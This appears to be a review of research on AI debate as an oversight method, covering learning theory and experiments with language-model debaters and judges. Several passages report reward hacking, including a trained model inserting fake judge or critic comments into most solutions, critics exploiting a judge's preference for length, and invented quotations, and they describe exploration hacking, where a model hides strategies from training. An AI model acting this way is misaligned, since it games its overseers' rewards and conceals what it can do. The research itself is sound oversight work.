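Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to debate reading-comprehension questions as prover and estimator. They designed the rewards to follow the theory, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the learning method, not just the models' size. However, they trained only one small model, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training, so their experiment cannot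 separate the two explanations.

### Learning without regret

Players can reach an equilibrium by playing the same game many times and learning from the results. A player's *regret* is the difference between what they earned and what they would have earned by sticking to the single best choice throughout. Suppose Alice picks one of two arguments in each of 100 rounds, and Bob wins a round if he has prepared for the one she picks. If Bob prepares for the first argument 70 times, Alice could have won 70 rounds by always using the second. If she won only 55, her regret is 15. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

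In a zero-sum game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach an equilibrium. Suppose each learner has an average regret of at most ε. Then no single argument would have earned Alice more than ε above her average payoff against Bob's average strategy, and the same is true for Bob. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

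This result is about average play. Alice and Bob might keep cycling through their options, with Alice switching arguments whenever Bob catches up, and still use each option half the time overall. Training normally produces the latest version of a model, not an average of all its versions, so the model people use may be far from the equilibrium.

Debaters also have far more than two arguments to choose from. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats every possible sentence as a separate choice. With N choices, a debater can keep total regret over T rounds to roughly √(T ln N). If a sentence contains 1,000 bits of information, N is 2^1000, but ln N is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds and to 0.01 after about 7 million.

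To achieve this, the learner needs an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has done so far. The learner must also add random noise before choosing. Without noise, Bob could predict Alice's choice in the two-argument game and win every round, even though she would have won at least half of them by always playing one of her two arguments. Chen and colleagues added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 questions, without training the models. The most successful of three versions made the judge choose the correct answer more often, but the improvement was barely significant in a one-sided test.

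Most possible sentences are useless in a debate. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that each argument in a small, unknown set of r arguments always earns more than any argument outside it. Their method keeps a short list of arguments and adds whichever would have done best against the opponent's recent play. Under this assumption, every argument added belongs to the hidden set. The method also limits *swap regret*, a stricter form of regret that measures how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one argument with another. This limit grows with r, not with the number of possible sentences.

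Buzaglo and colleagues offer AI debate as an example, but the two sides in a zero-sum debate cannot both have such a set. If they did, both would earn more when both argued well than when both argued badly, which is impossible because their payoffs always add up to the same total. The method can therefore help at most one debater in this way.

The larger problem is that the hidden set contains the arguments that earn the most reward, whether or not they are true. If invented quotations sway the judge, the method will find them. As Lechner and colleagues point out, both papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. Both also assume that the debaters play the same game each time, so they never have to work out how the judge decides new questions.

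### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues drop both simplifications. In their model, a new question arrives each round. Alice proposes yes or no and argues for it, Bob replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer. A round counts as a mistake if Alice proposes the wrong answer, whether or not she wins.

The debaters know a list of candidates for the judge's *standard*, the rule that turns a debate into a verdict, but they don't know which candidate is the real one. Under each candidate, every question has exactly one answer that Alice can defend against all possible replies. That answer is correct if the candidate is the real standard.

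Each verdict rules out the candidate standards that would have led to a different verdict, so the set of remaining candidates shrinks, much like the tenable set in the simulations. The real standard stays in the set as long as it was there at the start and the judge applies it without error. The debaters can stop making mistakes once the remaining candidates all give the same answers, even if they haven't identified the real standard.

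Debaters never learn directly which of their past answers were wrong, which makes their task harder than ordinary learning from examples. For each remaining candidate standard, they have to count the mistakes they would have made if it were the real one.

### Why winning is a poor guide

In one of the examples, the question in every round is whether the bypass reduced traffic. Alice answers and cites either the traffic counter or a survey. The judge finds one of these sources decisive and, if Alice cites it, rules according to what it shows. If she cites the other, the judge is undecided and adopts whatever Bob says. The debaters know neither the answer nor which source is decisive, so there are only four candidate standards.

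| Alice's answer | Source she cites | If Bob agrees with her | If Bob contradicts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Decisive | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Right | Inconclusive | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| Wrong | Decisive | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| Wrong | Inconclusive | Alice wins | Alice loses |

Alice starts with one of the four combinations at random. She keeps it while she wins, and replaces it with an untried one when she loses. This strategy minimises her losses in the worst case.

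In Bob's worst case, Alice has the right answer and the decisive source from the start, so he loses all T rounds whatever he says. If he judges strategies only by their worst-case losses, always agreeing with Alice is as good as any other. But Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive source, and if Bob always agrees, she wins with them and never changes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 rounds. It is closer to T/3, because Alice can also switch to this combination after losing with another.

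Alice wins almost every round in this case, but the first verdict eliminates only one of the four candidates, and later verdicts eliminate none. The real standard is among the three that remain, but neither debater adopts the right answer.

Lechner and colleagues propose that Bob should minimise regret instead. They do not count a loss against him if Alice had the right answer and an argument that no reply could beat. Always contradicting Alice is a perfect strategy by this measure, because Bob then loses only the rounds he could not have won. Every combination except the right answer with the decisive source now fails, and Alice tries an average of 1.5 failing combinations before she finds it. One of the three failing combinations has the right answer and so is not a mistake, which makes the expected number of mistakes 1.

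They also prove that the total number of mistakes is at most the two debaters' combined regret. Let U be the number of rounds, out of T, in which Alice had the right answer and an unbeatable argument. All her mistakes fall in the other T − U rounds. Exactly one debater loses each round, so their losses sum to T. Bob's regret is his losses minus U, and Alice's regret equals her losses, since she could have avoided them all had she known the standard. Their combined regret is therefore T − U.

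The example may make ordinary rewards look worse than they are. If Bob always agrees with Alice and she wins, he earns nothing, and he would earn more by contradicting her. Training that rewarded him for winning would probably teach him to contradict her, provided he tried it. The failure comes from judging strategies only by their worst case, which gives Bob no reason to prefer useful strategies to useless ones.

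### Opponents and partners

Even debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can fail to learn. In another example, one question may come up repeatedly, and the judge always answers it correctly, whatever the debaters say. There are also endlessly many other questions, and both debaters know that the answer to each is no. On each of these, Alice has to choose between an argument that wins and one that lets Bob decide the verdict. She cannot tell which is which on a new question, so in the worst case she expects to lose half of all rounds.

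Now suppose Alice makes a new guess each time the recurring question comes up. She still loses no more than half of all rounds on average, so she is playing as well as possible by the worst-case measure. But if the recurring question comes up in all T rounds, she makes T/2 mistakes on average, even though she could have learned the answer from the first verdict. Two debaters who cooperate to get answers right make at most one mistake in those same rounds.

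Lechner and colleagues describe learning in such cases as impossible for opposed debaters, but they prove only that some opposed debaters who meet the worst-case guarantee fail to learn. An Alice who remembered the first verdict would have the same guarantee and would make at most one mistake on the recurring question.

Trainers could not reward this kind of cooperation directly, because to reward truth they would need to know the right answers. If they instead rewarded both debaters whenever the judge sided with Alice, the two could earn the reward by misleading the judge together.

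Cooperating debaters are still useful in theory, because they show how much anyone could learn from a given judge. Their opponent is a questioner who chooses the questions and verdicts to cause as many mistakes as possible. At least one candidate standard must fit all the verdicts, and at the end the questioner picks the remaining candidate that makes the most of the debaters' answers wrong. The *debate learning dimension*, d, is the number of mistakes the questioner can force when the debaters play as well as possible. Lechner and colleagues prove that d is the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee if they do not choose at random. If d is infinite, they cannot guarantee any finite limit.

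For example, suppose the question is always whether the council approved the bypass. If it did, exactly one of 20 files contains the record. Each debater opens one file per round, and the judge rules that the council approved the bypass only if one of those two files contains the record. The debaters can check all the files in ten rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make five mistakes whichever answer is right, and none afterwards. No fixed plan can guarantee fewer, so d = 5.

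### What wrong verdicts cost

Now suppose the judge overlooks the record the first ten times a debater opens the right file. The debaters then need 110 rounds to open every file 11 times and be sure that no record exists. If they keep alternating their answers, they can make 55 mistakes instead of five. Lechner and colleagues prove that choosing at random does not avoid this problem. For every d there are cases in which k wrong verdicts force the debaters to make on the order of k × d mistakes.

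In ordinary *online learning*, the learner makes a prediction and then sees the answer. If k of the answers it sees are wrong, it can limit its mistakes to about k, plus terms that grow more slowly than k, so over a long period its error rate falls to the rate of wrong answers. A wrong verdict in a debate can do more damage because it can eliminate the real standard. In the example, the debaters then discard the one file that matters and have to search all the others again before they return to it.

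A second example shows that a debater's error rate may stay above the judge's. Suppose the right answer is the same for every question, but the debaters do not know whether it is yes or no. On each new question, one of the four pairs of argument and reply leads to the wrong verdict. Debaters who choose at random get the right verdict three-quarters of the time. If they instead always give the answer that most past verdicts supported, they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many rounds they play.

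Then suppose that in a random third of rounds, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters say. The share of right verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts now contain no information, so the debaters can do no better than guess. An ordinary learner who saw the answers directly, with a third of them wrong, could still find the truth by following the majority.

Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, expect a judge's random errors to average out during training, and worry only about systematic ones. The two views are compatible, because the errors in these examples are systematic. They always favour the wrong answer or hide the one decisive file. A few errors of this kind can do more harm than many random ones. If the judge in the second example instead reversed a random third of all verdicts, 7/12 would still be right, and following the majority would work.

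If the debaters know that at most k verdicts will be wrong, they can limit the damage by running 4k copies of the best learning method. They give the answer most copies produce, then pick one copy at random to conduct the debate and learn from the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. When the majority answer is wrong, at least 2k copies produced it, and at least k of these are uncorrupted, meaning they have received only right verdicts. The chance that the chosen copy is uncorrupted and learns from its mistake is therefore at least one in four. Each uncorrupted copy can learn from a mistake at most d times, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 4 × 4k × d, or 16kd. With ten wrong verdicts and d = 5, the limit is 800 mistakes.

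These calculations assume that, apart from a limited number of errors, only the right answer can be defended against every reply. This assumption fails if the judge has a lasting blind spot.

### Training debaters on mathematics problems

Early attempts to train language models to debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report an improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in August 2026, instead examines how the debaters' own answers change over a long period of training.

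In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's reward depends on another model's judgement. *Reward hacking* means exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

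In the debate version, the same model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the right answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison where they rewarded Alice for being right. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

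| Training | What decided Alice's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | A judge who read only her solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | A judge who also read Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Known answers | A program that checked her final answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, she did not develop this habit, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. Lasting accuracy matters for questions without known answers, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

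The evidence comes from only eight runs: three without a critic, four with debate and one with known answers. The researchers report a 99.87 per cent probability that debate reached the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve Alice's solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

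The result also depended on limiting what Bob could say. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured lengthy answers. The researchers think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players.

Bob relied on invented quotations in the runs with a weaker judge, which could not reason before voting. Letting Alice reply in these runs made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, although she too became more aggressive.

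### Stable play and honest play

A win rate can stay steady while both debaters improve at the same pace, so the DeepMind researchers matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob for roughly the first 40 per cent of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

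They also started some runs by telling Alice to give wrong answers and, in some cases, telling Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. Alice's accuracy still rose to about the same peak as without these instructions. This is some evidence that the outcome does not depend heavily on the debaters' initial behavior, although an instruction is much easier to overcome than a learned habit.

The experiment suggests that debate training can stabilize, and that Alice's answers can be better when it does, but it does not show that both debaters become honest. Alice still gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the problems. Bob was rewarded only for votes against Alice, so although he often conceded early in training, he rarely did so later, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out some real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of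 problems.

In a separate test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the known answers to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong with reasonable accuracy, but he improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. A debater can therefore know the right answer and still struggle to convince the judge.

The experiment also doesn't show that the debaters had found their best strategies. Matching them against slightly different versions of themselves can show that small changes no longer help, which is a sign of a *local* equilibrium. The safety argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs an approximate *global* equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. Even an approximate global equilibrium may not be enough if honesty gains little in a single run, because a debater who lies could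 still get close to the best possible payoff.

Training can accidentally stop short of a global equilibrium if every small change makes a debater worse but a large one would make it better. Buhl and colleagues worry more about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument because he does not want people to know about it, and his results would look stable even though using it would have changed them.

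They therefore require *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models are not missing large rewards. One idea is to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring from many attempts by a trusted model. Another is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she probably had no serious weakness that Bob was failing to exploit. But if Bob is deliberately avoiding an argument, he may keep avoiding it during the extra training. The guarantees are also useful only if the judge is reliable, because a debater who explores more thoroughly will also find more of the judge's weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues expect that a robust guarantee will require new ways of examining a model's internals, and they do not yet know how to provide one.

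## What experiments with people and language models show

Experiments on debate mostly measure adoption, meaning how often the judge or the debaters end up with the right answer. The researchers know the answer beforehand and let people or language models argue about it. How well debate appears to work depends on what the researchers compare it with and on how well the judge would do alone.

### Weak judges and stronger critics

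*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests whether a weak judge can tell if a stronger model has solved a problem, using 976 programming tasks and 120 grid-pattern puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and defended it, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. For comparison, the proposer also defended solutions without a critic, a setup called *consultancy*.

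The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves every solution scores badly. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked something for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from a critic, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
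| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three rows, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking claims itself. The share of wrong solutions that these judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

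The experiment tests the assumption that the judge is competent. The judge needed to be able to check a claim, but not to solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone but gained a lot from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59 per cent of its programming tasks and gained almost nothing. With only five pairings, the researchers cannot separate the effect of these abilities from that of other differences between the models.

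Longer debates did not help. In the first three pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A critic who names an input on which a program fails gives the judge something to check in one step, whereas in the theory debaters need many rounds to narrow a dispute that far. Longer debates may still matter for questions where no single objection is so easy to check.

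### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o cited sources and argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

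Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate's final advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the advantage for sceptics could be due to chance. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

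Debate's ten-point overall advantage over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. According to the published figures, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when the adviser was wrong. If judges had responded in the same way to an adviser who was right about 70 per cent of the time, they would have done as well as they did with debate.

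This experiment also tests the judge's competence, particularly the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. We learn less from it about dishonest evidence, because both debaters used real reference sources.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, and each of the 507 participants judged only one question, with two possible answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who talked to a single adviser.

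The people who read debates had started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had recruited many who held a false belief about the subject. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. So the result is good evidence that debate weakened false beliefs, but not as good evidence that it led people to true ones.

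Language models made less consistent judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which may be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, a drop too large to be chance, so debates may make judges less accurate when they cannot follow the arguments.

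### When only the debaters can read the passage

Earlier experiments made the judge weak by hiding information. The debaters could read a long passage and quote from it, while the judge had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Michael and colleagues ran such an experiment with human judges in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges with a single adviser in that experiment made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

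In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate also did better than consultancy. The stronger judges reached 75.6 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5 per cent for a judge who could read the passage. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made single advisers more persuasive. We would expect this pattern if lies are harder to defend against an opponent than the truth is.

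These experiments test whether judges have enough time and evidence, as the feature debates did in theory. The judge sees only what the debaters choose to quote before the debate ends, and the 17-point gap suggests how much this limit reduces the judge's accuracy.

Experiments that hide the passage from the judge may exaggerate how much debate helps the judge to reason. When the passage is hidden, every relevant quotation gives the judge new evidence, even if the debaters reason no better than the judge. A judge who can read the passage already has that evidence, so debaters can help only by pointing out something the judge has overlooked or misunderstood. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives this explanation for why debate's advantage shrinks when the passage is visible. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues on mathematics, coding and logic, in which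 debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy.

### Experts who may concede

In most judged debates, each debater has to defend one answer to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this format with a discussion in which the debaters could concede. The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. A weaker model judged each exchange.

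| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No expert help | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two experts arguing independently | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which experts could concede | 62.1% |

This is weaker support for letting experts change their minds than it appears, because a judge who had trusted the better expert in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time. The experts also reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of questions, and the one judge whose behaviour the researchers report in detail accepted almost every agreement. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come from experts who agreed on the wrong answer.

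We can use the published figures to work out how often each expert gave up its answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Expert | Switched when wrong | Switched when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o readily changed its answers, but whether it conceded was almost unrelated to who was right. Kimi K2 conceded less often and more selectively. A discussion leads towards the truth only if debaters abandon false answers more readily than true ones.

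The advantage of conceding also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues tried judges of different strengths with one of the two pairs of experts, and the stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debates. The models were instructed to cooperate, so the experiment does not test what happens when an expert wants to mislead the judge.

### Discussion without a judge

Several models can also discuss a question and then vote on the answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They averaged results over seven tests, using five copies of a model.

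| Model | One copy alone | Best form of discussion, then a vote | A vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

Their explanation is that each copy's belief in the right answer behaves like a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

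Suppose a copy gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. If the other copies are also right 60 per cent of the time, three of the five answers are right on average. The new weights are then 9 and 6, which again gives 60 per cent. In general, if a copy has a total weight of A, believes the right answer with probability p and sees N answers, its expected new belief is

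(pA + pN)/(A + N) = p.

The belief may rise or fall in any one discussion, but on average it stays the same. The theorem holds only if the copies whose answers a model receives are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

A vote does better because, when copies make mistakes independently, the wrong ones tend to be outvoted. If each of five copies is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one round of the discussion just described, a vote would be right only 67.5 per cent of the time. The average copy is as accurate as before, but all five have seen the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

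In practice, discussion sometimes did much more harm. On simple arithmetic, a vote among copies of Qwen2.5-7B was right 99 per cent of the time without discussion and 67 per cent after three rounds.

The model treats an argument only as a vote for its conclusion. Choi and colleagues' results therefore suggest that these small language models gained little from reading each other's reasons. They revised their answers, but not reliably in the right direction. When the researchers prevented copies from changing right answers, accuracy after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 per cent. This requires knowing the truth already, as does the rule that blocks truth-removing arguments in the simulations.

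### When discussion beats voting

Later work shows what can break the symmetry that a martingale depends on. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi and colleagues' theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a vote if some response is strongly consistent with the truth. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes training that makes models better at criticising what they read, so that their beliefs drift towards the right answer.

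In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten starting answers and kept the five that differed most, instead of sampling only five. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79 to 91 per cent. But having the right answer in the discussion was not enough to make the models choose it. Final accuracy improved by much less, and differed from that of an ordinary vote by between −2 and +4 percentage points, depending on the test.

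They then trained the models to state their confidence and to take each other's confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, giving them more weight raises the expected belief in the truth. Combined with the varied starting answers, this training beat voting on every test for both models, though sometimes by less than one point.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether any model had the right answer and whether the group chose it. In one experiment, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B discussed 300 questions.

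| | Before discussion | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy had the right answer | 84.0% | 76.3% |
| The majority vote was right | 72.3% | 76.3% |

The discussion made the vote right on 12 more questions. But on at least 23 questions, one or more copies began with the right answer and none gave it at the end. As the copies came to agree, those with a correct minority view sometimes dropped it before the others adopted it.

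Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the quality of an argument. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length and removed the stated answers. Both models favoured the right answer more after reading the correct argument, on both sets of questions. This is good evidence that the models do more than count votes, at least when they are given the argument.

The mix of participants matters too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, researchers told some language models to start from a true belief about the subject of a debate and others from a false one. Panels of seven models then read the debate, gave their answers and discussed them.

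| Panel | Minority models with the true belief that gave up a right answer | Minority models with the false belief that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models and personas | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among identical copies of a language model, the false view was more persuasive than the true one, and only the mixed panels became more accurate through discussion. Discussing a debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before and 62.2 per cent after.

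### Debaters who persuade themselves

Debaters who want to win may revise their beliefs in the wrong direction before the debate begins. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2019) surveyed debaters at two international competitions, in Munich and Rotterdam. The 100 teams of two learned their topic only 15 minutes before each debate and were randomly assigned a side to defend.

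The researchers asked debaters how likely factual statements were to be true. More accurate answers gave a better chance of winning 30 euros, so debaters had a reason to report what they believed. By the end of the preparation time, before hearing their opponents, debaters had become more inclined to believe whatever suited their side. The two sides' beliefs differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Debaters also gave more money to charities aligned with their side and were more confident that other teams defending it would win. They had thought of more arguments for their own side than against it, which could explain about half of the effect.

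About an hour of debate did not close the gaps between them. Afterwards, the gap in factual beliefs was slightly smaller and the gap in donations slightly larger, but both changes could be due to chance. Their factual beliefs were still further apart than at the start of the competition.

This experiment tested how willing people are to revise their views when they are trying to win. Simulated debaters must abandon a position once an argument has ruled it out, but nothing forced these debaters to do so. We cannot tell from it whether sound arguments would have changed their minds, because the organisers chose topics with good arguments on both sides, and some of the factual statements were side issues, such as how many Americans wanted more regulation of technology companies. The comparison also used only 18 sets of answers, so it could have missed a modest convergence.

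If language models persuade themselves in a similar way, an honest debater told to defend a false answer might sincerely come to believe it. Spinelli and Carro's *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?* found that models are most persuasive when they defend what they believe, but this does not settle whether the truth would still have an advantage. The tests used 145 moral questions and matters of opinion, which have no objectively right answers, so the results do not show that true beliefs are more persuasive than false ones.

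### How to measure the tenable set

None of these experiments measures the tenable set directly. They record which answer someone gives, but not which other answers that person could still defend. When a judge moves from a wrong answer to the right one, the debate may have ruled out every false position or only the one the judge first held.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring whether the right answer remains tenable, by counting how often at least one model still gives it. But an answer can be tenable even if no model gives it, and a model can keep repeating an answer that the others have refuted.

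When a dispute involves only a few propositions, researchers could ask participants directly about every position. The three propositions in the bypass dispute allow eight positions. Before and after the debate, each resident could mark each position as possible or ruled out and say which one they believe. If a resident still marks the true position, (1,1,1), as possible after the debate, the truth has survived for them. The number of false positions they have newly ruled out measures elimination, and the position they say they believe shows whether they have adopted the truth.

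Twenty propositions allow more than a million positions, too many to ask about. Late in a debate, perhaps 16 positions are left, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them all. Researchers who know the truth could instead ask about the true position and its 20 neighbours, which each get one proposition wrong. Random arguments tend to rule out these neighbours late, so 21 questions would check whether the true position survives and cover many of the false positions that are hardest to rule out.

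Researchers could also start from the arguments. They would write out each argument with its unstated premises, ask every participant whether they accept it, and use a program to work out which positions remain tenable for each person. Participants who accept different arguments would have different tenable sets. Comparing the program's answer with the positions people mark as possible would also test the simulations' assumption that people notice what their beliefs commit them to.

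Any such experiment needs several connected propositions with known answers, but most debate experiments test only one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* goes slightly further. After a debate about one claim, the researchers asked some people about a related claim instead. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original claim before the debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

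People also seldom rule anything out completely. Researchers would probably have to ask people how likely they think each position is, and count it as ruled out below some threshold, such as 1 per cent. They would then need to ask again some days later, because a dismissed position may seem possible again, which would violate the rule that the tenable set never grows.
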